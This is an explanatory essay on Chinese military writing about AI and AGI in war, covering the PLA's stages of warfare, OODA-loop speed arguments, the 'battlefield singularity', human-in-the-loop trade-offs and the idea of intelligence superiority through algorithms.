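# The battlefield singularity and Chinese strategic thinking on AGI in war

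## Background: the PLA, its stages of warfare and the kinds of AI

Since 2016, officers and scholars in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, have argued in print about what very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would do to war. Some expect combat to become too fast for human commanders to follow, and a few have asked whether a machine as intelligent as a person would change the idea of war itself. Others in the PLA and in Chinese universities expect AI to bring better weapons and faster staff work, with people still deciding the outcome. Their predictions, and how seriously they mean them, matter outside China too. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the PLA measures its concepts and forces against the United States, its "strong enemy", and China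 is speeding up its work on military AI.

It is harder to establish how seriously they mean it. Most of the debate takes place in signed articles, which carry less authority than a defence white paper or a Party plan, and outsiders see little of what the army does with the technology. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that there is too little reliable information to measure accurately how far AI has entered the PLA's forces. Unmanned systems are visible, but PLA researchers themselves think AI that helps to command a battle is far off, and they worry about political risk, unreliable systems, poor data and a shortage of skilled people.

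### A Party army and its institutions

The PLA answers to the Communist Party, and the Party writes this into its national plans. The current plan, published in English translation as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, pledges the Party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces and gives ultimate responsibility to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping. Events in 2026 showed that this control extends to the most senior generals. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that the removal in August of Zhang Youxia, the commission's vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, left Xi and one general as the only active members of a commission that once had seven. In September the Party expelled both men for what China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from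 CPC, military* (2026) termed serious violations of discipline and law. A month later, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), the leadership raised the remaining general to the Politburo, the Party's top governing body.

The question of who or what should command therefore has a political side in the PLA that it lacks in most armies. Nouwens suggests that continuing corruption at the top could make AI-assisted command more attractive to the leadership, as a way to bypass disloyal officers.

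Most of the military authors in the debate work for, or publish through, a handful of bodies:

- The Central Military Commission is the Party body that commands the PLA; its Science and Technology Commission follows new weapons technology.
- The Academy of Military Science is the PLA's think-tank and publishes *The Science of Military Strategy*, a standard work on how the army understands war.
- The National Defense University, directly under the Central Military Commission, trains the most senior commanders.
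- The National University of Defense Technology does technical research, including work on an "external brain" to help commanders.
- *PLA Daily* (解放军报) is the army's official newspaper, and its Military Forum pages carry signed articles on future war.

The translator of Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025) explains that editors at *PLA Daily* review what they print for agreement with military and Party positions. Publication there therefore means that the army is willing to let its officers read an article, but not necessarily that it has adopted the article's views.

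### From mechanized to intelligentized warfare

PLA writers divide modern war into stages according to what wins it. Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), a survey from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies of Chinese military texts, gives the clearest account of this scheme in English. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* starts from three ingredients of war: materials, energy and information. In mechanized warfare (机械化战争), armies win with materials and energy, by building tanks, ships and aircraft in large numbers and using them to destroy the enemy's people and equipment.

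Informatized warfare (信息化战争) is the PLA's name for war centred on networks, sensors and precision weapons. Information is the scarce resource in this stage. A military that has it can coordinate its services efficiently and paralyse the enemy's chain of command, for instance by cyberattack, without destroying the units below. Computers collect, sort and pass on information, and a human commander decides what to do with it.

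The move to intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) changes how decisions are made. Li Shijiang and two colleagues at the National Defense University define it as war "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods", without specifying how much AI is required. Other authors whom Iida surveys are more concrete. Xu Chunlei and his co-authors, writing in *PLA Daily* in 2020, describe the command systems of informatized war as external tools of the human brain. In the next stage, they write, these systems become an extension of the brain, a "command brain" in which officer and machine reach decisions jointly. Unmanned systems would do most of the fighting at the front, while people would move to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns. The battlefield would also expand to include the "cognitive domain", meaning the perceptions and judgment of national leaders and commanders.

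Official texts quickly adopted this vocabulary. In its 2015 defence white paper, the government described war as moving faster towards informatization and made "informatized local wars" the basis of its military planning. In the 2019 white paper, it described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon". The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits the PLA to pursuing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization at once, and to developing "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and the means to counter them faster. Nishanth P, in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (2026), argues that the plan strengthens the existing course. Its wording also shows that the stages overlap in practice, so an army can still be buying basic armoured vehicles while it experiments with drone swarms.

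Chinese writers have never quite agreed on where the third stage, intelligentization, begins, and they use the word for both a revolution in warfare and an upgrade to informatized warfare. Major General Wang Kebin, who directed the former General Staff's informatization department, wrote in 2015 of a single information revolution that moves from digital equipment to networks to intelligent systems, with intelligentization completing informatization. Analyst Elsa Kania's 2017 essay for The Strategy Bridge, *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化*, takes its title from those three steps. Li Minghai of the National Defense University instead treats intelligentization as a new age, comparable to the agrarian, industrial and information ages. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes the middle view that the new warfare must grow out of the old, because AI is a kind of information technology, but could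 still prove as revolutionary as nuclear weapons if the technology develops far enough.

### The OODA loop and the place of the human

Much of the argument about speed uses the OODA loop, a concept from the American colonel John Boyd. It describes combat as a repeating cycle in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle sooner forces the other to respond to a situation that has already changed. Kania notes that the loop recurs in the writings of PLA thinkers, who expect AI to make it much faster.

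Air defence shows how this affects the human role. Suppose a battery's radar detects a missile forty kilometres away, approaching at one kilometre a second, so the battery has forty seconds before impact. If the interceptor must launch fifteen seconds before impact, that leaves twenty-five seconds to observe the missile, orient (work out whether it is really hostile and what it is aimed at) and decide whether to fire.

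With a human in the loop, an officer approves each launch. If checking one target takes ten seconds, the officer can deal with two missiles in time but not eight. With a human on the loop, the system picks targets and fires by itself while the officer supervises and can cancel a launch. All eight missiles now get a response, but the officer has about three seconds to consider each one, so may have little practical ability to intervene. With a human out of the loop, people set the rules beforehand, such as which airspace to defend and against what, and take no part in individual decisions to fire.

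In 2019, Academy of Military Science researchers led by Yuan Yun applied this kind of reasoning to the PLA. In Iida's summary, they would give machines command of tactical actions such as air, missile and network defence, where slow human reactions cause failures. People should still command directly in politically sensitive cases, for special objectives and in confusing surroundings. In planning a campaign, a larger set of operations with a common aim, machines could do some of the assigning of tasks and resources. Strategy would stay with people, including decisions on when to start and stop fighting and control of weapons that could kill on a large scale.

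Their scheme doesn't distinguish between a machine with command authority whose decisions an officer watches and can cancel, and one with no officer at all. This matters in the air-defence case. Rong and Hu also leave out the middle option, a supervisor on the loop, when they ask whether people should be in the loop with full oversight or out of it with complete autonomy. Many practical disputes are about this option, because having a supervisor with three seconds per target is hard to tell apart from having no supervisor.

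### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

How much a strategist expects of AI depends on the kind of AI. Narrow AI does one kind of task, sometimes far better than any person. The Taipei Times (2025) gave as examples Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the structure of proteins. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and made a deep impression on the PLA, is also narrow AI. It could plan many moves ahead, but only in Go, where the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board.

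Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A single AGI system could in principle plan a campaign, write the software for a drone and interpret an intercepted message. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most such tasks. The literature does not always separate the two. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as reaching "or even" exceeding human skill at most or all tasks, which covers both. The distinction matters in war because AGI would give an army the equivalent of many more competent staff officers, while a superintelligence might make plans that the opposing army could not understand.

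Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are hard to classify because they handle many kinds of task but are not equally good at all of them. Early in their article, Rong and Hu say that large models only "prefigure" a future AGI, but later they treat these models as already a representative form of it. Some of what they write about AGI is therefore about software that existed when they wrote.

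### One Chinese term, two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, adds to the difficulty because it can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "for general use". A general-purpose AI may be only a system with many uses, which a company can buy today. Officials also use 通用 for ordinary commercial products. They call a large model a 通用大模型 if it is general-purpose rather than built for a single industry.

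A phrase from the 2026 Five-Year Plan shows how much the choice of translation can affect the meaning. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quoted the Chinese as 探索通用人工智能发展路径. This can be translated as "explore paths towards artificial general intelligence", which would mean the Chinese state has begun to look for a route to machines that match human abilities, or as "explore ways of developing general-purpose AI", which would mean it wants more versatile software. EUCLERA's translators used "general AI", which largely preserves the ambiguity. The organisation Concordia AI used "AGI" in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), but warned that the Chinese term does not necessarily carry the associations of the English one.

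Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* (2026) went further, calling the phrase the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Yet the same Chinese characters appear in the government's 2017 AI plan. Either the 2017 plan was the first to refer to AGI, or the phrase meant something weaker then and may still mean that now.

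The choice of translation can decide a study's conclusion. Matthew Johnson, in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), read 通用人工智能 as AGI throughout many central and local documents and found a sustained state effort to build it. The translator of Rong and Hu's article objects that much of this evidence fits general-purpose AI better.

Always reading the term in its weak sense, as a product with many uses, would also be a mistake. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (Heide, 2023) cites a definition in the state-run *Economic Daily* that includes autonomy and creativity. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) is an interview with a scientist whose institute works on agents with core human cognitive abilities. Georgetown University's translators chose "general purpose" for its title, a cautious translation that probably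 understates the ambition.

Readers have to judge the term's meaning from context, and in the Five-Year Plan the context is inconclusive. The sentence after the disputed phrase is about general-purpose and industry-specific models, which favours the weaker reading, but "exploring paths" is an odd way to describe something firms already sell, which suggests the stronger one. Rong and Hu's article is clearer. They write out the Chinese term once and then use the Latin letters "AGI", and the editor's note describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans.

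### The positions in the debate

Some writers expect a battlefield singularity (战场奇点), the point at which combat becomes too fast for human thought. The idea reached the PLA's press in 2016. Others think algorithms will provide the decisive advantage and want China to win intelligence superiority (制智权), meaning control of the contest between the two sides' machine and human intelligence. A third group imagines wars in which machines fight machines and soldiers leave the front. Defenders of the army's political tradition reply that people decide wars and must keep command of them. Sceptics expect AI to improve the existing way of fighting without overturning it. Rong and Hu argue that AGI would disrupt the concept of war far more than mechanization or informatization did, but would leave the essence of war in human hands.

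## The battlefield singularity: war too fast for human commanders

Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College, set out the idea of a battlefield singularity on 18 March 2016 in "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game", an article on China Military Online, the army's news site. Kania (2017) summarized his argument in English in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of PLA writing on AI. She paraphrases Chen and gives only a few of the Chinese terms, so her account is a more reliable guide to the outline of his claim than to how confident he was in it.

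Chen expects armies to use AI and closer integration of people and machines (人机融合) to make decisions ever faster, because speed gives them the initiative. As the tempo of operations rises, the human mind may no longer keep up. Commanders would then have to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" (人在回路上), where they keep final authority but take no part in individual combat decisions. Intelligent machines would do most of the fighting, while people remain as planners, administrators and commanders. Kania attributes these expectations to "certain PLA thinkers", though her notes for the passage cite only Chen.

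In Chinese, 奇点 also refers to the technological singularity, the supposed moment when machines become more intelligent than people and keep improving beyond human understanding. Chen's prediction does not depend on AGI, because even a simple program that reacts in a thousandth of a second could help bring about the battlefield singularity.

The "ultimate" human authority in Chen's prediction is hard to reconcile with the rest of it, because a supervisor with only seconds per target has little control. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes a further step, in which operators first move "on the loop", where they supervise the machines, and then lose that role too as the machines outpace them. Human authority would then amount to the power to start the fighting, set its limits and stop it. American writers have a similar idea, "hyperwar", and Scharre's *Hyperwar* also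 describes a "singularity" in warfare that people cannot keep up with.

The argument has lasted better in the PLA's press than the word "singularity". In November 2026 Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) published an article on *PLA Daily*'s Military Forum page about how AI changes the way armies understand a battle. They treat the physical limits of the brain as a bottleneck and describe algorithms that analyse electromagnetic and network data in seconds or milliseconds. They write that the traditional cycle of finding a target, judging the enemy's intention and reaching a decision is usually slower than the battle, so the commander is always reacting late. This could support Chen's conclusion, but they never mention a singularity.

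### Why each side would keep speeding up

The argument from speed starts with the advantage a force gains by completing its OODA loop faster than its opponent. Suppose two forces each need ten minutes to spot a target, identify it, approve an attack and fire. If one automates part of the work and cuts the time to five minutes, the other must also automate or find a way to avoid the contest. Once the slower force catches up, neither side has an advantage and both have a reason to cut the time again.

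Human approval takes up a larger share of the cycle as the other steps get faster. If sensing, communication and preparing the weapon take nine minutes of the ten-minute cycle, and an officer's approval takes one, the officer accounts for a tenth of the total. If machines cut their nine minutes to six seconds, the cycle lasts 66 seconds and the officer accounts for 91 per cent of it. Making the machines ten times faster again would save only about five seconds, but removing the approval would cut the cycle from 66 seconds to six. An army in this position gains almost no speed from better machines unless it also changes the officer's role. Chen expects this pressure to push people out of the loop.

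The arithmetic is sound, but the argument also assumes that acting sooner is worth the extra mistakes that come with less checking, and that the enemy has no easier response than speeding up too. Often the enemy does have one. On 18 May 2021 a Military Forum page of *PLA Daily* carried a short article by Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao on how to survive when being discovered means being destroyed. They advise a force that has just attacked to scatter and hide before the enemy can complete one OODA loop against it, which doesn't require the force to have a faster loop of its own.

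Zhang and Meng describe a slightly different human limit from Chen's. They argue that when there is more information than a brain can process, its judgments become less accurate. They would therefore have people judge quality and machines handle quantity, which frees the commander for strategy and weighing values. They also want commanders to stop looking for the best possible plan, because on a battlefield it keeps changing. Instead, a commander should have the machine quickly list the options with their odds and downsides, then pick one that is good enough and adaptable. Zhang and Meng thus expect AI to make commanders faster, whereas Chen expects it to leave them behind.

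Even Chinese scholars who doubt that AI will transform war accept that it speeds up the decision loop. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), of China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, agree that AI accelerates this loop, which they call the Boyd cycle, but they regard current AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules and makes informatized warfare more efficient. The dispute is therefore over how much AI speeds up the loop and for which decisions.

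### AlphaGo and the PLA

Chen's article appeared three days after AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol, which it won four games to one. Kania observes that the PLA, which usually learns from other countries' wars, drew on a board game in its early thinking on AI. The match prompted a series of high-level seminars. By 2 April 2016 *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Science, had published a summary of a workshop on what the result meant for military command. Participants came from the Academy, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. In August the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department wrote in the Party journal *Seeking Truth* of AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support.

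AlphaGo went on to beat China's best players. In June 2017 Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao wrote in *PLA Daily* that the Go board resembles the battlefield, the game resembles the art of war, and the player plans like a commander facing a mighty army. According to Kania, influential PLA strategists took the match as proof that AI could be integral to wartime decisions, and perhaps contribute something that human minds could not.

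AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol is poor evidence for a battlefield singularity. Go players take turns, so AlphaGo could not move again until Lee had moved, and he had two hours of thinking time in each game. AlphaGo won because it chose better moves, and choosing them ten times faster would have gained it nothing. Speed matters in war because the enemy, unlike a Go player, doesn't have to wait for a turn.

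The comparison with Go is also weak because Go players can see the whole board, while armies hide their forces and build decoys. Better sensors only partly solve this problem. A *PLA Daily* article of 5 November 2026, *A Look at Uncertainty in Intelligentized Command*, argues that AI has made the battlefield more transparent but has not removed uncertainty from command, because uncertainty is now less visible and present in every link of the chain. For example, a computer vision system that labels a decoy as a missile launcher gives the commander a clear but false picture.

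AlphaGo also practiced in a way no army can, by playing about thirty million games against itself, with the rules of Go determining the winner of each. A military system can fight millions of battles only in a simulator, and people write the simulator's rules. Kania notes that the PLA lacks combat experience and has struggled to make its training realistic, which makes simulation attractive. But the PLA also has little recent experience of its own to check a simulator against, so a program might learn to win simulated battles that don't resemble a real war.

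AlphaGo weakened the common belief that machines were a long way from matching a commander's intuition. Strong Go players rely heavily on a similar feel for the position, which many people before 2016 had expected machines to take far longer to match. In January 2017 Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, seriously asked whether AI would command future wars. Go is a reasonable model for a bounded problem with known rules and a measurable result, such as assigning interceptors to incoming missiles, but not for a whole war, as some PLA authors said early on. In a September 2017 article calling for "cool thinking" on AI, Li Renbo and Huang Jin warned that it was not "all powerful" and that the army should choose its uses according to real operational needs.

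### From three days to ten minutes

In *PLA Daily* (2021), Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu illustrated the acceleration of war by listing the length of the OODA loop in five wars, and concluded that warfare was entering an age of the "instant kill". Their article appeared on the same page as Lu and Liu's advice on hiding.

| War | Length of the loop | Reduction from the previous war |
|---|---|---|
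| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days | |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours | 24-fold |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | 9.5-fold |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | 1.9-fold |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | near real time | no figure |

The loop shrank from three days in 1991 to ten minutes in 2003, a 432-fold reduction. That is equivalent to halving every sixteen months for twelve years. If both figures measure the same quantity, and it had kept falling at this rate, humans would soon have had no time to make decisions.

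The entire measured fall came before modern AI. Deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, began to spread only in the second half of the 2000s. Satellites, data links, precision weapons and drones are more likely causes, and all belong to what the PLA calls informatized warfare. A Chinese defence-industry expert whom Kania cites likewise said in 2017 that war had reached "OODA 2.0", in which machines collect information and help to analyse it, and that the AI-enabled "OODA 3.0" was still to come. The figures therefore show that war can accelerate greatly without AI, but not how much speed AI will add.

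The times also probably don't measure commanders' decisions. Li and his co-authors don't define them or give a source. Three days would fit the time needed to plan a strike and add it to an air force's schedule. Ten minutes would fit an attack by an aircraft already overhead on a target that has just appeared. If that is what the numbers mean, the list compares two different tasks, and part of the 432-fold fall comes from switching between them.

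The entry for 2020 is the most revealing. It refers to drones that both find and strike targets (察打一体), the kind Azerbaijan used against Armenian forces. Such a drone carries both a camera and a missile, so nobody has to pass the target's position to another unit and wait for a second aircraft. Almost no time passes between finding a target and firing on it, even though an operator on the ground still watches the screen and decides to fire.

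Higher command did not speed up to match. The loop supposedly shrank from three days in the Gulf War to almost nothing in the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, yet both wars lasted about six weeks. A short loop also does little for an army that cannot complete the first step, observing. Lu and Liu recall that Yugoslav forces in the Kosovo war hid their equipment in mountains and forests and kept more than 80 per cent of their combat strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. The neighbouring article, which gives the loop times, puts NATO's loop in that war at three hours.

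The series does support a more modest claim. One minute of human approval takes up 0.02 per cent of a three-day cycle and 10 per cent of a ten-minute cycle. For attacks on single targets that appear without warning, whether to keep that minute of approval is now worth debating, which it was not in 1991. Li and his co-authors call decisions that rest only on a commander's experience too slow for the coming battlefield, but their article as a whole is a warning about the dangers of intelligentized operations. They describe AI systems as black boxes whose results people can neither explain nor reliably predict, and they think the danger grows with a machine's autonomy.

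### When approvals arrive faster than an officer can give them

A hypothetical example shows what happens at the point Chen has in mind. An officer who needs 30 seconds to check and approve each attack can handle 120 an hour. If requests come in at 200 an hour, the backlog grows by 80 every hour that the fighting continues at that pace. A request that arrives after one hour waits 40 minutes, and one that arrives after three hours waits two hours. Most of the targets will have moved before the officer gets to them.

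Delays begin before the officer reaches full capacity, because requests arrive in bunches. If they come at random moments at an average of 100 an hour, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 75 seconds before the officer looks at a request. At 114 an hour, which is 95 per cent of capacity, the average wait is nearly five minutes. A headquarters that copes on an ordinary day can therefore fall behind quickly when the fighting intensifies slightly.

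Adding officers works when the problem is the number of decisions. Two can approve 240 requests an hour, which clears the queue, and seventeen could handle 2,000. But more officers don't help when a single decision leaves too little time. If a missile will strike unless the interceptor launches within 25 seconds, an officer who needs 30 seconds will be too late, however many others are on duty. Only this second problem puts a hard limit on human control. Much of the PLA's writing on speed treats the two problems as one, which makes the battlefield look closer to a singularity.

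An army can also let the system fire at one class of target without an officer's approval. Suppose that 120 of the 200 requests concern missiles and drones entering airspace that the army has closed to all traffic. If the system handles these alone, the officer has 80 cases an hour left, and the average wait falls to 30 seconds. The officer can give most attention to cases where a mistake would be worst, such as a vehicle in a town. But nobody checks the delegated cases one by one, so if an airliner strays into the closed zone, its safety depends entirely on the software.

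Commanders can set rules in advance for the same purpose, making one careful decision in place of many hurried ones. An officer might spend twenty minutes before a battle deciding what the system may attack, where, and until when. How far those rules determine the weapon's actions depends on its type. Li and his co-authors distinguish "rule-type" weapons, which follow fixed instructions, from "adaptive" weapons, which pursue a commander's intention, and "deliberative" weapons, which work out and adjust their own actions from a general concept of the operation. A general instruction covers more situations than a fixed rule, including some the officer never imagined, but the officer can predict less about what the weapon will do.

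The last option is to slow the fight, which is easier for an attacker than for a defender. An attacker chooses its own targets and can keep to 120 strikes an hour if that is all its commanders can approve. A defender has to deal with however many missiles the enemy sends, though it can reduce that number by hiding, dispersing and using decoys, as Lu and Liu recommend. They also propose striking the enemy's bases and airfields first, which would leave the enemy with fewer missiles to launch but brings the separate danger of pre-emption.

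The PLA's command habits would make its queues worse. Kania describes a reluctance to delegate authority and a practice called "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), in which senior officers use modern communications to bypass the levels below and direct individual units. If three brigades each produce 70 requests an hour, their three commanders can easily keep up, but a single superior who insists on approving all 210 will fall behind. She thinks these habits could lead generals who distrust their subordinates to favor AI, or to refuse to delegate to machines as well. She found no consensus in the PLA on taking people out of the loop, and thought a rapid move to full autonomy unlikely.

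### Which parts of war run at machine speed

Some military tasks had passed the point Chen describes before 2016. Kania gives air defence and ship-borne defence against ballistic missiles as examples of operations that already involve a high degree of automation. Much of cyber defence and electronic warfare also has to work faster than a person can react. In all of these tasks, physics or the enemy leaves very little time to respond, and the machine has a fairly well-defined problem to solve. People have accepted automation here because without it they would often be hit.

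Faster decisions do less to speed up the movement of forces. The Taiwan Strait is roughly 180 kilometres wide, and a ship at 20 knots needs about five hours to cross it. A commander who spends ten minutes deciding whether to send the ship adds about 3 per cent to the time the operation takes. AI can help the commander use those ten minutes better, but eliminating them would barely change when the ship arrives. Supplies, repairs and troop movements cause similar delays.

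Campaign planning lies somewhere in between. Staff officers spend much of their time collecting reports, drafting options and estimating their outcomes, and software can do parts of this far faster. PLA researchers have studied Deep Green, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in the mid-2000s to generate and compare courses of action for a battlefield commander. Getting ten plans in a minute saves a staff hours of drafting, but someone still has to choose among them and decide what losses the aim is worth, and having more plans may slow that choice.

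Recent evidence suggests that military AI saves time mainly in the earlier steps. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cites the American Maven Smart System, which fuses sensor data, detects and tracks objects, and supports decisions. Systems of this kind can classify patterns, flag anomalies and produce possible responses in seconds. The commentary argues that working out an opponent's intent is much harder to speed up, because leaders have to weigh rival explanations, consult allies and consider how their own actions will look. It bases this claim on reasoning rather than measurement. Neither RSIS nor Zhang and Meng give before-and-after times for any real operation, so it remains uncertain how many minutes AI has saved in combat, and at which step.

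The PLA's own units seem to face more ordinary obstacles. In a November *PLA Daily* article, Zhang Xicheng (2026) accepts that AI is pushing war abruptly into a new form, but complains that some units with new equipment still plan and command by old habits. Advanced machines become scattered "technological ornaments", he writes, if data does not flow between them and the army lacks people who understand both algorithms and tactics. In such units, missing data links or untrained staff may cause the longest delays, in which case removing the commander would not make them much faster.

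Political decisions seem furthest from any singularity. RSIS gives the example of China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Taiwan detected the ships and aircraft quickly, but it was unclear whether they were a political signal, coercion, deterrence or preparation for an attack. Faster sensors would not have resolved this uncertainty about Beijing's intentions. The commentary also cites two false alarms. In 1983 Soviet warning systems indicated a possible missile attack, and in 1995 Russian leaders had to judge whether a rocket launched from Norway was a threat. In both cases people used the available time to reconsider, and no counterattack followed.

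Fast decisions at lower levels of command can still leave political leaders less time to decide, so Chen's prediction has some force even for them. RSIS points out that responding to a warning takes less certainty than understanding it, so a government may raise its readiness or move forces while it is still working out what is happening. The other side sees the movement, has to interpret it, and may take precautions of its own. If automated systems shorten each of these steps to minutes, the two sides' forces could change the crisis before either government understands how it began. RSIS therefore recommends sorting responses before a crisis by whether the opponent can see them and whether a government can reverse them. An internal alert can follow a machine's warning at once, but a visible deployment should wait until someone has judged what the warning means.

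## Algorithms as the decisive edge: the idea of intelligence superiority

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by choosing better moves, and some Chinese writers think this kind of advantage will be more central to future war than speed alone. They expect the side with better algorithms to understand the battlefield more accurately, plan better and therefore win. They call this advantage intelligence superiority (制智权).

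### What intelligence superiority would control

PLA writers modelled the term 制智权 on older ones. In 制空权, control of the air, 制 means "control", 空 "air" and 权 "power". 制信息权, control of information, replaces 空 with 信息 ("information"), and 制智权 replaces it with 智, the capacity to think and judge. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, a comparison of Chinese and Russian military writing, explain that in Chinese theory each form of war has its own kind of superiority. In mechanized warfare it was superiority in firepower and manoeuvre, along with control of the land, sea or air. In informatized warfare it was a clearer picture of the battlefield than the enemy had. In intelligentized warfare an army still needs the clearer picture, but it must also act on it sooner than the enemy and disrupt the enemy's thinking.

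Control of the air comes in degrees. Aita Moriki (2025), in a Japanese study of how the PLA sees future air war, cites the US Air Force's definition of air superiority as enough control to operate at a given time and place without interference from enemy aircraft and missiles. By analogy, intelligence superiority might only require an army to identify targets and plan better than its enemy at a particular time and place, such as for two days around one strait.

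One weakness of the analogy is that a headquarters could lose intelligence superiority without knowing it, because decoys that mislead its software give no warning. Troops who lose control of the air soon notice, because enemy aircraft attack them.

According to Puranen and Kukkola, Chinese authors expect this superiority to come from better algorithms, better and more plentiful data, and the ability to disrupt the opponent's thinking. Because people work jointly with the machines, frightening or misleading a general into rejecting a correct recommendation helps the enemy as much as breaking the software would. The researchers Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning call this side of the struggle "cognitive confrontation", according to Brent Eastwood's *A Smarter Battlefield?* (Jamestown Foundation, 2019). Li Shihua and his co-authors describe the contest of data, models and algorithms as the ultimate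 duel of human intelligence, since people design the machines on both sides.

English readers can easily miss the idea in translation. In 2018 the state news agency Xinhua listed six key concepts of intelligentized operations, the first of which was 制智为要, roughly "control of intelligence comes first". Eastwood translates it as "system intelligence is central", which loses the parallel with "control of the air".

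### From data to weapons

Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng gave a practical version of the argument in *PLA Daily* on 11 February 2020. They want the PLA to build advantages in data, computing power, algorithms and the control of weapons, with intelligence superiority as the "key support" for the whole chain. They use a hypothetical missile launcher, disguised as a truck and leaving a shed, to show what each part would do and how an enemy could break it.

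The chain starts with data. Li and Zhao call informatized war a war with people in the loop and intelligentized war one with "data in the loop", so the two sides compete first for control of data. Satellites, drones, underwater sensors and electronic receivers would feed one store of battlefield data, with every observation tied to the same clock and map. Machines would do most of the sorting that analysts now do by hand. In the example, a satellite photographs the truck, a receiver picks up a short radio signal from the same road, and a drone records the engine's heat. The truck's crew can avoid some of this detection by keeping radio silence or moving under cover. Their army can also falsify navigation and timing signals, so that three observations of one truck appear to show three trucks.

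Computing power turns the separate observations into a single picture. Li and Zhao want cloud systems to link isolated data, recognise images and speech, and forecast where a target will be. With enough computing power, the system matches the photograph, the radio signal and the heat image while the truck is still on the road. But an enemy can cut the links to the data centres or attack their electricity supply, and demand for computing could outgrow capacity. Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese colonel, surveyed about 370 articles on military theory from *PLA Daily* for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Some of the writers think only quantum computers could let AI learn within minutes or seconds, as fast as a complex battle changes.

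Li and Zhao call algorithms the core of the chain because they turn the picture into a plan. An algorithm would assess whether the truck is worth a missile and what the enemy will probably do next. It should also find connections that logical reasoning would miss, and improve through repeated simulated battles. For instance, it might discover that fuel deliveries to a village rise two days before launchers arrive. But an enemy who learns of this pattern could mislead the algorithm by sending fuel to villages where it has no launchers.

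The weapon is the last link in the chain. Commanders load targets and routes into it before launch or update them in flight. As the weapon nears its target, it compares what its sensors detect with stored images and corrects its aim. The enemy can jam the updates or park a heated decoy nearby. If the chain works, Li and Zhao expect it to keep the enemy observing and orienting without ever reaching a decision.

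If each of the four links in this chain works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works 41 per cent of the time. Perfect algorithms would raise this to 51 per cent. If the enemy then halved the reliability of the data, it would fall to 26 per cent, below the 41 per cent of an army with ordinary algorithms and intact data. Li and Zhao's own scheme therefore suggests that algorithms are necessary, but that an army can lose its advantage at any link.

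The PLA is already building systems along these lines. Defense One (2025) described the Intelligent Precision Strike System from Norinco, a Chinese state arms maker, as part of an effort to combine data from many units through AI and cloud computing. The aim is to form "dynamic kill networks", in which any sensor that finds a target can pass it to the weapon best placed to strike.

### The algorithm game and the control of escalation

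In *PLA Daily* in January 2019, Li Minghai predicted that the contest between whole military systems would become an "algorithm game" (算法博弈), in which superiority in algorithms would determine superiority in war. *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson, 2019) traces the phrase to algorithmic game theory, a field that combines computer science with the study of how competitors make choices. Civilian researchers use it for problems such as planning border patrols and protecting infrastructure from terrorists.

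In Li's account, the side with better algorithms can predict the situation quickly and accurately, devise the best way to fight, and perhaps win before the battle begins, an ideal that goes back to Sun Tzu. "Digital staff officers" would automate some decisions. Eastwood adds that Li expects quantum computing to produce new plans as fast as the enemy changes its own, and a "cloud brain" to connect combat units. Li gives no concrete steps for building the cloud brain, which Eastwood thinks may be many decades away.

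Li hopes that algorithms will lift the fog of war, the uncertainty commanders face. They could well do so for existing facts, such as a submarine's position, if sensors collect enough traces of it. Predicting what an enemy will do is harder, as game theory shows. Suppose a guard can protect one of two gates each night, and gate A is worth twice as much to a thief as gate B. If the guard always stands at A, the thief always robs B. The guard does best by choosing at random, with a two-thirds chance of standing at A, so that the thief's expected gain is the same at either gate. A superb algorithm could work out these odds, but it couldn't predict where the guard will stand tonight. A capable enemy can also make its plans hard to predict by choosing at random.

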